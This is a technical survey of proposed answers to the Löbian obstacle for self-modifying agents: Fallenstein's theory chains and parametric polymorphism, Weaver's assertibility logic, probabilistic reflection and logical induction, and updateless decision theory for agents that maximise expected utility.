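The earlier argument shows that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. This time they are also sound, because the added axiom is true whenever the next theory is consistent. They don't prove that ZFC is inconsistent. With Con(ZFC) added, each Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, but not that Uₙ₊₁ + Con(ZFC) is, so the argument with D does not apply. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had already answered a question from Haim Gaifman by finding a sound sequence in which each theory proves the next consistent.

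Consistency is enough for some goals. A consistent theory containing PA proves no false statement of the form "for every t, θ(t)", where a finite calculation can check θ(t) for each t. Let G be "for every t, the world has not been destroyed by time t". If a finite calculation can determine what happens up to time t and whether the agent does b, then "if b, then G" also has this form. An agent using Uₙ can therefore prove that any statement "if b, then G" its successor proves in Uₙ₊₁ is true, and can approve the successor. Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to agents that weigh outcomes over time, provided that they give later outcomes less and less weight.

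Each theory is still strictly weaker than the one before, since Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent and Uₙ₊₁ does not prove this itself. But logicians also commonly measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, according to how much transfinite induction the theory can prove. These ordinals never increase along the chain, and they cannot decrease forever, so from some point on they are all equal. Fallenstein conjectures that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA.

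However, the chain covers only goals whose failure a finite check can show, which excludes "the button gets pressed at some time." Its agents can trust their successors to avoid a harm, but not, in general, to get something done.

### An unspecified number of steps

Fallenstein's other proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. Add a new symbol κ to the language of PA, standing for some natural number about which the theory knows almost nothing. The theory, V, has the following axiom for every formula φ(x), which may mention κ:

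if κ > 0, then for every n, if φ(n) is provable in V, then φ(n) holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Löb's theorem does not make V inconsistent, because V cannot prove that κ > 0. When φ is the statement 0 = 1, the axiom yields only "if κ > 0, then V is consistent".

V is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose V's axioms are true when κ is k. Then so is everything V proves. Every provable φ is therefore true of k, which is what the new axioms require when κ is k + 1. By induction, V's axioms are true for every value of κ.

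Instead of proving that nothing bad will ever happen, the agent now has to prove that nothing bad will happen for κ steps. It can approve a successor with the same theory and the same rule:

1. The successor acts only if V proves that nothing bad will happen in the κ steps from then on.
2. If κ > 0, the axiom implies that nothing bad will happen in the κ − 1 steps from then on.
3. Building the successor takes one step, which the agent can prove harmless. Together this makes κ steps.
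4. If κ = 0, there are no steps in which anything bad could happen.

In both cases, building the successor is safe for κ steps. Each approval uses up one step, but the successor starts again with the full κ, so the chain can go on indefinitely.

The agent's standard is stricter than it looks. V is true for every value of κ, so if V proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the action is safe for any number of steps. We can draw this conclusion from outside V. The agent, reasoning in V, accepts each particular approval but cannot conclude that every action it approves is safe for any number of steps.

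It is hard to say what κ would mean to such an agent, since nothing in its surroundings corresponds to κ. A person who knew what the symbol was for would want the action to be safe for ever. The method also suits some goals better than others. If the agent has to prove that a button gets pressed within κ steps, it must press it immediately, since κ might be 0. This avoids the procrastination paradox, but the agent would refuse to wait even when waiting was better and it could be certain of pressing the button tomorrow.

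### Knowing the rule without endorsing the results

In the tiling model, the agent has all the self-knowledge that premise 2 of the tempting argument requires. It has its successor's complete program, can prove that the successor acts only on proofs in S, and can check any such proof. Since the agent follows the same rule, it knows itself equally well. Its difficulty is with premise 3, where it would have to conclude that what the successor proves is true. It resembles Alexander's machine that knows its own code but does not know that it is factive, and learning more about the program would not help either of them.

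The two repairs that keep the theory sound also limit what the agent can prove about its own trust. In Fallenstein's sound chain, each agent can prove that the next theory is consistent, but PA cannot prove that every theory in the chain proves its successor consistent. With parametric polymorphism, the agent has reflection for its own theory under a condition it can never prove.

The obstacle concerns what S proves, but one can object that the agent need not rely on S alone. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent which applies its reasoning to the world must already believe, outside its logic, that the logic is sound. This belief would extend to proofs from any source, including a successor, and so would remove the obstacle. The argument resembles Horsten's case of the mathematician who finds that she has been relying on the consistency of PA all along.

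Such a belief matters only if it affects what the agent does, which we could arrange in several ways. We could add the soundness of S to the agent's axioms. The agent would then use a stronger theory and could approve successors that use S, but not successors as strong as itself. Or we could let the agent act on any proof in S that somebody shows it or tells it about. This handles the assistant and the very long proof, but not successors, because the agent must decide whether to approve a successor before the successor has proved anything.

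Finally, we could write the approval into the agent's rule, so that it may always build a successor that follows the same rule, as long as building it is harmless. If S is sound, an agent whose only goal is to avoid some harm can follow this rule safely, because its successors still need a proof for every other action. But an agent that wants the button pressed can leave its program unchanged and do nothing forever without breaking the rule, since this counts as building an approved successor.

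## Asserting that one's theorems are assertible

An agent that has proved that A is provable in S may still be unable to conclude A. Weaver proposes that it reason about assertibility instead. A sentence is assertible, in his sense, if there is a perfect rational justification for it, and □A stands for "A is assertible". In mathematics such a justification is a proof, though not necessarily a formal proof from a fixed list of axioms. Weaver (2011), in *The semantic conception of proof*, describes such a proof as an argument that compels rational acceptance of its conclusion. The consistency of PA could be assertible even though PA does not prove it.

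Weaver adds a predicate □ for assertibility to the language and gives axioms for it instead of defining it in simpler terms. The predicate can be applied to the code number of any sentence, including sentences that contain □.

### Six axioms

Write ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ∃ for "there is" and ↔ for "if and only if". The axioms in Weaver's 2013 paper on rational agency are:

1. □(A ∨ B) ↔ (□A ∨ □B). A disjunction is assertible exactly when one of its parts is.
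2. □(A ∧ B) ↔ (□A ∧ □B). A conjunction is assertible exactly when both parts are.
3. ∃n □A(n) → □(∃n A(n)). If some instance is assertible, so is the claim that there is one.
4. □(∀n A(n)) ↔ ∀n □A(n). A general statement is assertible exactly when all its instances are.
5. □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Whatever follows by modus ponens from assertible sentences is assertible.
6. A → □A. If A, then A is assertible.

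Axiom 4 includes the step from instances to the general statement, which Weaver does not think is always valid. Suppose a program takes numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, computes aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ, and verifies that they differ. Because Fermat's last theorem is true, the program always produces a proof of the instance it is given, but nobody would accept the program as a proof of the theorem. To justify axiom 4, Weaver allows proofs to be infinitely long, so that the proofs of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on together form a single proof of the general statement. This builds the ω-rule into the notion of assertibility.

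### Capture without release

Weaver calls axiom 6 capture. He reads "if A, then B" constructively, as the claim that any proof of A can be turned into a proof of B. An argument counts as a proof only if a reasoner can recognise it as one, so a proof of A also shows that A is assertible. Under a classical reading the axiom looks false, since Goldbach's conjecture might be true without anyone being able to justify it. Artemov and Protopopescu (2014), in *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic*, adopt the same principle for knowledge, and note that read classically it would amount to a form of omniscience.

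The converse, □A → A, is called release, and Weaver leaves it out. Suppose q proves that p is a proof of A. The natural way to get a proof of A is to discard q and keep p, but Weaver (2011) points out in *Truth and the liar paradox* that this works only if proofs are reliable, which is what release was supposed to establish. As an axiom, release would affirm the soundness of every proof, including proofs that use release. Adding Con(S) to S is different, because the new axiom affirms only the consistency of the old theory.

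In 2011 Weaver did accept release as a rule, which lets a reasoner infer A once it has proved □A. Like Parikh's rule, it does not apply when □A is merely assumed.

The logic is intuitionistic, which means that "A or not A", the law of excluded middle, is not assumed for sentences containing □. The negation ¬A abbreviates "if A, then 0 = 1", and ¬¬A does not imply A. Weaver uses this logic because the validity of one proof can depend on the validity of another, possibly in a circle. For example, let A be the sentence "p is not a proof of A", and let p be the argument "By inspection, p is not a proof of A". If p were a proof of A, it would prove a falsehood, so p is not a proof of A. But if we can see this by inspection, p is a correct argument for A. Weaver concludes that we cannot assume every claim of the form "p proves A" is definitely true or false.

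Purely arithmetical sentences do not raise this problem, so he adds excluded middle for them as an axiom and keeps all the usual theorems of PA. With capture, "A or ¬A" then implies □A or □¬A, so either Goldbach's conjecture or its negation is assertible, even if no finite argument settles the matter. Allowing infinite proofs makes this less surprising, but it also puts assertibility well beyond what any person could justify.

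### "This sentence is not assertible"

The diagonal lemma provides a sentence L that is equivalent to ¬□L. Weaver's axioms settle a good deal about it:

1. *¬L.* Suppose L. Then L is not assertible, by the equivalence. But L is assertible, by capture. This is a contradiction.
2. *If □L, then □(0 = 1).* Line 1 and capture give □¬L. If L is assertible too, then so is the contradiction between them.
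3. *¬¬□L.* Suppose ¬□L. Then L, by the equivalence, which contradicts line 1.

No contradiction follows from these lines. L is false, the claim that L is not assertible is also false, and if L were assertible, then 0 = 1 would be assertible too. Line 3 would give □L in classical logic, but it does not here.

Adding release as a conditional leads to a contradiction, because it gives □L → L, which together with line 1 yields ¬□L, contradicting line 3. Adding excluded middle instead makes every sentence assertible, and so makes the notion useless. Line 3 rules out ¬□L, so excluded middle gives □L. Then 0 = 1 is assertible by line 2, and everything follows from 0 = 1. If release is also adopted as a rule, the result is a contradiction.

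Even without these additions, there is an uncomfortable result. If 0 = 1 is not assertible, then by line 2 neither is L, which contradicts line 3. So the axioms prove

¬¬□(0 = 1).

A reasoner that accepts the axioms therefore cannot add that 0 = 1 is not assertible. That claim, ¬□(0 = 1), is release for the sentence 0 = 1, by the definition of negation.

Artemov and Protopopescu's logic of knowledge does include the principle that no contradiction is known. It can include this principle because its language has no sentence like L.

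The result does not depend on the vagueness of "assertible", since it also holds for a formal notion of provability. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) describes HA\*, which extends Heyting arithmetic (HA), the intuitionistic counterpart of PA, with the axiom "if A, then A is provable in HA\*" for every A. According to *Lewis meets Brouwer* (2017), HA\* proves a strong form of Löb's theorem, "if (if A is provable, then A), then A". Taking 0 = 1 for A gives ¬¬Prov(0 = 1). If HA\* is consistent, this theorem is false on a classical reading, so proving it is not a sign that 0 = 1 has a proof.

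### A theory that proves its theorems assertible

Let S be a theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA. In his 2013 paper, Weaver extends it to a theory S□. Its main axioms are those of S, the six axioms for □, and the axioms of logic and induction for all formulas, including those with □. He then adds one more, the jump axiom:

for every g, if g is the code of a main axiom, then □(g).

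For each main axiom, S□ already proves by capture that the axiom is assertible. The jump axiom is the general statement that all the main axioms are assertible. This does not follow from the instances, so Weaver has to assume it.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that S□ proves two things about itself:

- every theorem of S□ is assertible, and
- Con(S□) is assertible.

The proof follows the informal argument that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, with "assertible" in place of "true":

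1. All the main axioms are assertible, by the jump axiom.
2. The jump axiom is assertible too. It is a single sentence, so capture is enough.
3. Modus ponens leads from assertible sentences to assertible sentences, by axioms 4 and 5.
4. By induction on the number of lines in a proof, every theorem is assertible.
5. S□ proves that each statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S□" is provable in S□, by the two-case argument. By line 4, each of these statements is assertible.
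6. By axiom 4, the general statement is assertible, and this is Con(S□).

Line 4 uses induction for a formula containing □. Without the corresponding induction for truth, CT⁻ could not complete the same argument.

The proof does not violate Gödel's theorem, because it ends with □Con(S□), and deriving Con(S□) from that would require release. It does not violate Löb's theorem either, because S□ proves "if A is provable in S□, then □A" for every A, but not "if A is provable in S□, then A".

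### What false sentences the theory avoids

Theorem 3.1 establishes little by itself. Every model of S becomes a model of S□ if we interpret □ as holding of every sentence. This shows that S□ is consistent if S is, but under this interpretation "every theorem is assertible" is trivial.

By Theorem 3.2, if S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S□ does not prove A, □A, □□A, or A preceded by any larger number of boxes. So if S is sound, every arithmetical sentence that S□ proves assertible is true.

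In the proof, Weaver rejects sentences in stages. At stage 0, he rejects the false sentences of arithmetic but no sentence of the form □A. At each later stage, he also rejects □A if he rejected A at the stage before. He rejects "if A, then B" from the first stage at which he has rejected B but not A. He never rejects capture, because he always rejects A before □A. He rejects release for 0 = 1 at stage 0, because he has rejected 0 = 1 but not □(0 = 1). He then checks that no axiom of S□ is ever rejected and that modus ponens never leads from unrejected sentences to a rejected one.

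Weaver's *Reasoning about constructive concepts* (2011) used a similar construction for a theory in which one can define the concept behind Russell's paradox. He took the simplicity of the proof as a sign that the theory was very weak.

S has to be sound, not just consistent. If S is T (PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent), then S□ proves that 0 = 1 is provable in S□ and, by Theorem 3.1, also proves □(0 = 1).

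### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver now lets the machine from his four cases of failed trust use S□, and he adds the box rule, under which □A permits any action that A permits. This deals with all four cases. A proof that A is provable is now enough to permit the action, because S□ can infer □A from it. If the machine has proved that every A(n) is provable, then every A(n) is assertible, and by axiom 4 so is "for every n, A(n)".

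In an interview with MIRI, Weaver illustrates the disjunctive case with a spaceship. Suppose he can show that if the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, is true, the ship will not blow up, and that if it is false, there is a proof that the ship will not blow up. He still cannot conclude that the ship is safe. But the ship's safety is assertible in both cases, by capture in the first and by Theorem 3.1 in the second, so he may build it under the box rule.

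Weaver had rejected the idea of ignoring every reference to provability, and the box rule does not go that far. His axioms do not let us derive □(Con(PA) → 0 = 1) from "if Con(PA) is provable, then so is 0 = 1", because □A → □B does not imply □(A → B).

By Theorem 3.2, the rule is safe for arithmetical sentences if S is sound. It lets the machine act on any arithmetical sentence A for which S□ proves A, □A, □□A or A preceded by more boxes. A computer can list these sentences, and any arithmetical sentence that follows from them by logic is also among them. They include Con(S□), so the machine acts as though it had a stronger theory than S. But if S is sound, Gödel's theorem applies to this stronger theory too, so its consistency is not among the sentences the machine may act on.

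### Delegating to an agent that acts

Weaver's first suggestion for a machine that rewrites itself or builds a successor is to let the second agent think but not act. The second agent is then a theorem-proving assistant whose results the first agent can already use. For self-modification, this could mean that the machine may rewrite only certain parts of its program.

A finite chain of agents can allow the successor to act if each agent accepts one □ fewer than the agent that built it. Suppose the first agent will act if it can prove that the action leads to □□□G, where G is the goal, and its successor requires □□G. Whatever the successor proves is assertible, so the first agent can conclude that building it leads to □□□G. The third agent requires □G, and the chain ends with the fourth, which requires G itself. These agents do not follow the box rule, because each accepts only a limited number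 of boxes.

For an endless chain, Weaver introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. Agent i requires κᵢ boxes in front of G. Any finite set of these axioms holds for suitable ordinary numbers, so adding them all to S introduces no contradiction. But no ordinary numbers satisfy all of them, since κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … would have to decrease forever. He assumes that versions of Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 still hold.

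They cannot both hold:

1. The extended theory proves that each statement "κ₁ ≥ n" is provable, because the first n axioms for the constants imply it.
2. By Theorem 3.1, each of these statements is assertible.
3. By axiom 4, "for every n, κ₁ ≥ n" is assertible.
4. Since κ₁ + 1 is also a number, κ₁ ≥ κ₁ + 1 is assertible, and therefore so is 0 = 1.

Every sentence is then assertible, including G, and capture adds as many boxes as an agent requires, so every agent may do anything. The problem is that axiom 4 lets us infer a general statement from its instances for the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on, while κ₁ has to be larger than all of these numbers. The finite chain does not have this problem.

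In the interview, Weaver says he prefers Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism among the available approaches. He also feels that "something essential is missing" from the way the problem is currently described.

### Weaver's view in 2025

In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) calls release as a conditional "the bad actor" in the paradox. The resulting contradiction is the Knower paradox with "assertible" in place of "known". Besides release, the derivation needs only the step from having proved L to □L, which hardly anyone would dispute. It does not need excluded middle or the full strength of capture.

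He has also become more doubtful about release as a rule. A constructive proof of □A is supposed to provide a proof of A, so inferring A seems justified in some settings. But adopting the rule globally means assuming that every compelling proof of □A provides a legitimate proof of A. If compelling proofs may use the rule, this assumption is as circular as the conditional.

The 2025 paper adds predicates for truth and meaningfulness. Because of the liar paradox, Weaver's theory, called ATM, requires "φ is true if and only if φ" only of meaningful sentences, and states it in the form

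if φ is meaningful, then □(φ is true if and only if φ).

In ATM, a sentence is grounded if it does not refer to truth in a circular way, and it is an axiom that every grounded sentence is meaningful. ATM does not decide whether the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", is meaningful. It proves that the liar is not meaningless, and that if the liar is meaningful, then 0 = 1 is assertible. With classical logic it would follow that 0 = 1 is assertible, but ATM leaves open whether it is. Weaver proves that ATM is consistent.

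For each theorem φ of ATM, "φ is assertible" and "φ is true" are also theorems. But ATM has no quantifiers, so unlike S□, it cannot express that all its theorems are assertible.

### Whether this is trust worth having

A reasoner that uses S□ can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible too. Suppose it has proved that "the spaceship is safe" is assertible. If it could rule out that "the spaceship fails" is also assertible, it could rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible, which leads to a contradiction.

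In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) accepts this. He grants that a rationally compelling proof of 0 = 1 would be outrageous, but writes that "outrageous" does not entail "false". We keep adding axioms to mathematics, and nothing outside mathematics guarantees that they will always be consistent with one another.

That is a reasonable attitude to an open-ended collection of future axioms. It is less satisfying for an agent deciding whether to launch a spaceship, which wants to know that the ship is safe and has learned only that its safety is assertible. Under the box rule, the agent acts on this anyway. Someone who believes that S is sound has a good reason to give the agent this rule, at least for arithmetical sentences, because Theorem 3.2 shows that the agent will never act on a false one. The agent cannot prove this about itself, because even a proof that S□ never proves 0 =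 1 assertible would give it a proof of Con(S□).

Parikh's rule is also safe for reasons that the agent cannot prove. □ lets the agent use assertibility in the middle of an argument, under a supposition or for all n at once, where Parikh's rule does not apply. This changes premise 3 of the tempting argument. The reasoner accepts that all members of S are assertible and concludes □Con(S), but still needs release, at least as a rule, to reach Con(S). Weaver still holds that we can go beyond any given axioms by affirming their consistency, and are perhaps even rationally compelled to do so, but his formal theory does not derive this from the assertibility of the axioms.

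## Trust based on probability instead of proof

Weaver's reasoner can conclude that the consistency of S is assertible, but not that S is consistent. Another way to weaken the conclusion is to let acceptance come in degrees. The reasoner gives each statement a probability between 0 and 1, and trusts a theory or successor if the reasoner gives a high probability to every conclusion of that theory or successor.

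### The preface paradox

If accepting a statement means being very confident of it, a reasoner can accept every statement in a collection without accepting that all of them are true. This doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who has checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Suppose the book makes 1,000 claims, each with a 99.9% probability of being true, and errors are independent. The probability that all the claims are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 claims, it is less than 1 in 20,000.

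The author accepts each claim and knows that they do, so premises 1 and 2 of the tempting argument hold. Premise 3 fails because the author has good reason to doubt that all the claims are true. Together, the claims also contradict the remark in the preface, so the author knowingly accepts an inconsistent set of statements, and this seems reasonable.

This depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose the author copied all 1,000 claims from a reference work that is either entirely right or entirely wrong. If the author is 99.9% sure that the work is right, the probability that all the claims are true is also 99.9%. Doubts about PA are mostly of this kind. Someone who is 99.9% sure that induction holds for every arithmetical formula can be equally sure of all the infinitely many induction axioms together.

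The paradox also does not arise for statements that a finite calculation can settle, such as "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", if the reasoner is certain of its calculations. When each of k statements has a probability of error of at most ε, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most k × ε. Here ε is 0, so the reasoner can be certain that any finite number of these statements are all true. If it is still uncertain about the general statement, that uncertainty must come from something other than the accumulation of small errors.

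### From certain instances to a general statement

In 1964 Haim Gaifman formulated a condition that would close this gap. The probability of "for every n, φ(n)" should be the limit of the probabilities of

φ(0), φ(0) and φ(1), φ(0) and φ(1) and φ(2), …

A reasoner that meets Gaifman's condition and is certain of every instance of a general statement is also certain of the statement itself. However, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no arithmetical formula can define probabilities that meet this condition and give every truth of arithmetic probability 1. The true sentences of arithmetic would be exactly those with probability 1, so such a formula would let us define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

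If a reasoner is certain of the result of every finite calculation, Gaifman's condition makes it certain of every true sentence with one quantifier, then of every true sentence with two, and so on. But arithmetic cannot define the set of its own true sentences, though it can define any probabilities that a computer can calculate. So a computable reasoner that is certain of finite calculations must violate Gaifman's condition for some formula, where it is more confident of the instances together than of the general statement. Mercier and colleagues look for a weaker set of conditions, but the most natural set they find still excludes computable probabilities.

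Giving up the condition can be interpreted as giving some weight to models like M, which have extra numbers, because the reasoner cannot rule them out. The reasoner then gives some probability to "PA is inconsistent" even if it is certain of every instance.

### A probability function that refers to itself

To trust its own judgement, a reasoner also needs to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They found that a language can contain a symbol for a probability function that assigns probabilities even to sentences containing that symbol, although no consistent theory of this kind can contain a truth predicate for its own language.

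*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the construction. A function P is coherent if we can distribute a total weight of 1 over possible models so that P(φ) is always the weight of the models in which φ is true. P must also give probability 1 to the theorems of a chosen theory. Now add a symbol for P to the language. We would like a reasoner with these probabilities to know what they are, which suggests the following requirement for all rational numbers a and b:

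a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The P inside the outer brackets is the symbol, and the others stand for the function itself. No coherent function meets this requirement. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the reasoner is certain that it is, so it is certain of G and P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, by the other half of the requirement the reasoner is not certain that P(G) < 1, so it is not certain of G, and P(G) is less than 1.

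The 2013 result keeps only one half:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Whenever one of the reasoner's probabilities lies in an open interval, the reasoner is now certain that it does. It can therefore know its probabilities to any number of decimal places, but it may not know them exactly.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the announcement on a discussion forum, illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the reasoner assigned the sentence less than 30%, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain that the sentence is true. If the reasoner assigned it more than 30%, the reasoner would be certain that it is false. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 30%. The reasoner is certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.001%, but assigns a 30% chance that it is slightly below 30%.

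To show that such a function exists, we start with any coherent P and list all the true statements of the form "a < P(φ) < b". Some coherent functions give probability 1 to everything on this list. We need a P that gives probability 1 to everything on its own list, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is one. The proof does not provide a way to compute it.

### What the weaker schema costs

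The reasoner's error about its own probabilities is smaller than any positive number, but it can still make the reasoner certain of a false sentence. One example is the earlier sentence G, which is equivalent to "P(G) < 1". The first half of the earlier argument still applies, so P(G) is 1. Because of the equivalence, the reasoner is then also certain that P(G) is less than 1, which is false.

The reasoner also cannot be certain that it satisfies the schema, even though it does. Suppose it were certain of this, and also that equivalent sentences have the same probability. The reasoner is certain that P(G) < 1, so by applying the schema to G, it concludes that "P(G) < 1" has probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so the reasoner concludes that P(G) = 1, which contradicts its certainty that P(G) < 1.

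*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves something similar about positive introspection, the principle that if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1. Adding this principle to a small set of axioms for probability makes them inconsistent, by an argument much like the Knower paradox. As in Schwarz's argument, the inconsistency comes from making the principle one of the reasoner's own axioms. The proof does not rule out a reasoner whose certainties all happen to satisfy the principle.

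A small error matters most when an agent considers an action that it is almost certain not to take. A commenter on the announcement gives an example. Let G now be the sentence "P(G) < 0.1", so its probability is 0.1. Action A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always pays 5. On average A pays 9, so the agent should choose A. But suppose it is certain that it will choose B. To evaluate A, it needs the probability of G if it chooses A, which is the probability of "G, and I choose A" divided by the probability of "I choose A". It knows only that both are smaller than any positive number it can name, so the schema permits it to believe their ratio is above 0.5. A then seems worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as it expected.

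*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* does not claim to remove the Löbian obstacle. Removing it would require a computable version of the paper's approach and a demonstration that a self-modifying agent can use that version.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give an algorithm, computable at least in principle, that assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them every day while a separate process slowly lists the theorems of a theory S. The probabilities act as prices, so if φ has probability 0.5 on day n, anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents that is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader who uses a reasonably fast program and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. They call a reasoner that meets this requirement a logical inductor.

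Their algorithm simulates all such traders and combines them into one. Each day it chooses prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist by a fixed-point theorem, which applies because traders must respond to small price changes with small changes in what they buy.

Two of their results concern consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and suppose that S is consistent and can represent computable functions. Then:

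- On day n, the inductor gives some probability to "no proof of a contradiction in S has f(n) or fewer symbols". As n grows, this probability tends to 1.
- The probability it gives to the general statement that S is consistent tends to a limit below 1. The limit is also above 0, unless S proves its own inconsistency.

To see why the first result holds, suppose that the price of these statements was below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy shares on some of those days. S is consistent, so each statement is true and a finite check eventually proves it, even if the check takes far longer than n days. Each share then pays a dollar. By waiting for its old shares to pay before buying more, the trader can profit without limit at a bounded risk.

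The second result also follows from a trading strategy. If the price of "S is inconsistent" fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on, spending no more than a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues value shares by what they could be worth given the listed theorems. No theorem ever rules out that S is inconsistent, so the trader's possible gains are unlimited, although the trader will never collect them if S is consistent. The price must therefore stay above some positive number.

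A logical inductor for PA thus comes to assign high probability to the failure of any particular search for a contradiction, long before the search is over, but never assigns probability 1 to the failure of all such searches. Its limiting probability for Con(PA) need not be high, because the requirement on traders does not ensure that an inductor generalises from instances to what Gödel called "empirical certainty".

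An inductor can trust a theory over every finite range and still be certain that the theory is inconsistent. This happens with T, the consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency. By the first result, an inductor for T becomes sure, for any given number of symbols, that no contradiction will turn up within that length. But it also becomes certain that a contradiction exists, because T proves that one does.

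The first result extends to theories stronger than S. An inductor for PA learns to expect that neither ZFC nor ZFC+MC will produce a contradiction within f(n) symbols, if these theories are consistent. Unlike Weaver in Koskensilta's example, the inductor comes to expect in advance that any particular check of C(n) will succeed, and it does so without accepting measurable cardinals.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this is easy to achieve. An algorithm that treated every theory as consistent until somebody found a contradiction would also achieve it, but it would be slow to detect inconsistent theories. An inductor is faster. Given a fast program that writes out a series of inconsistent theories, it learns to recognise them as inconsistent, even if the shortest contradictions are enormously long.

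One can also condition an inductor for PA on Con(PA). Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning on a sentence consistent with the theory yields an inductor for the theory with that sentence added. The reasoner can therefore move beyond PA, but conditioning on the negation of Con(PA) works equally well and yields an inductor for T, so the reasoner needs some other basis for choosing between them.

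### Trusting one's later judgement

An inductor can estimate its own probabilities with an error that shrinks over time, much as the 2013 schema requires. For each day n, let Gₙ be the sentence "on day n, the probability of this sentence is below 80%". The inductor's probability for Gₙ on day n tends to 80%, and it gets so close that no fast trader can predict whether it will be above or below 80%.

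Under the self-trust theorem, roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, it gives φ a probability of at least about p on that supposition. For example, even if it now expects φ to be false, its probability for φ given that it will later be 95% sure of φ is at least about 95%. This is a version of "if I come to accept φ, then φ" that allows for error, and it applies to the inductor's own reasoning instead of a weaker theory's.

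The trust principle doesn't hold with a sharp boundary. Let φ say that the reasoner's probability for φ next week will be below 50%. If that probability turns out to be 50% or more, φ is false, so the reasoner should give φ a conditional probability of 0. The theorem avoids this by letting the condition take effect gradually as the later probability rises past p. Given that its later probability will be extremely close to 50%, the reasoner now gives φ a probability of about 50%. It can trust its later self in general and still disagree with it about paradoxical sentences.

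This theorem is of limited use to an agent. It covers trust in the same inductor after more thought, but not in a successor of another design. The results also hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they have poor bounds on how long that is. An agent that must decide today whether to trust its successor therefore cannot tell whether enough time has passed. They also point out that the algorithm makes no decisions and uses its resources inefficiently.

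### Estimates from arguments that are not proofs

Mathematicians often have reasons short of proof to believe a conjecture. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether a program could weigh such reasons. Their "heuristic estimator" takes a statement and a set of arguments, and returns a probability. It assumes that two events are independent unless an argument gives a reason to think otherwise.

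A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N. This count grows without limit, so the estimated probability that there are infinitely many pairs is 1. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 also gives infinitely many pairs of primes with probability 1, until we take into account that one of the two numbers is always even. An estimated probability of 1 is therefore not a proof, since a new argument can overturn it.

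The presumption of independence also raises the preface paradox again. Christiano and colleagues mention a crude estimator that treats "for every x, φ(x)" as a very long conjunction of independent claims, and so gives almost every general statement a probability of 0. A good estimator would have to account for instances that hold for a common reason, as those of 0 + n = n do.

They list six properties that an estimator should have, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that had all six. One is that no further argument should be able to override a proof. They don't require that further arguments always bring the estimate closer to the truth, because they think that even a good estimator will sometimes do worse after considering a valid argument. An agent that relied on such estimates could not trust a successor merely because it had considered more arguments.

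### Agents that maximise expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to tiling, with agents that maximize expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes an obstacle but does not show that any design tiles. They offer what they call mathematical sketches of positive results. They define one agent as trusting another, or its own later self, if the first would not prefer to modify the second given the chance.

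Many agents fail this test for reasons unrelated to logic. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so most agents refuse. An agent that foresaw this refusal before the toss would want to rewrite itself so that it would pay.

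Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent starts by choosing a policy that specifies an action for every possible observation. Their first theorem assumes only *Policy Fairness*, which means that a policy's value depends on the outward behaviour it produces. Under this assumption, any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it. This is hardly trust, since the agent makes all its decisions at once, so it never has to rely on a later decision it cannot foresee.

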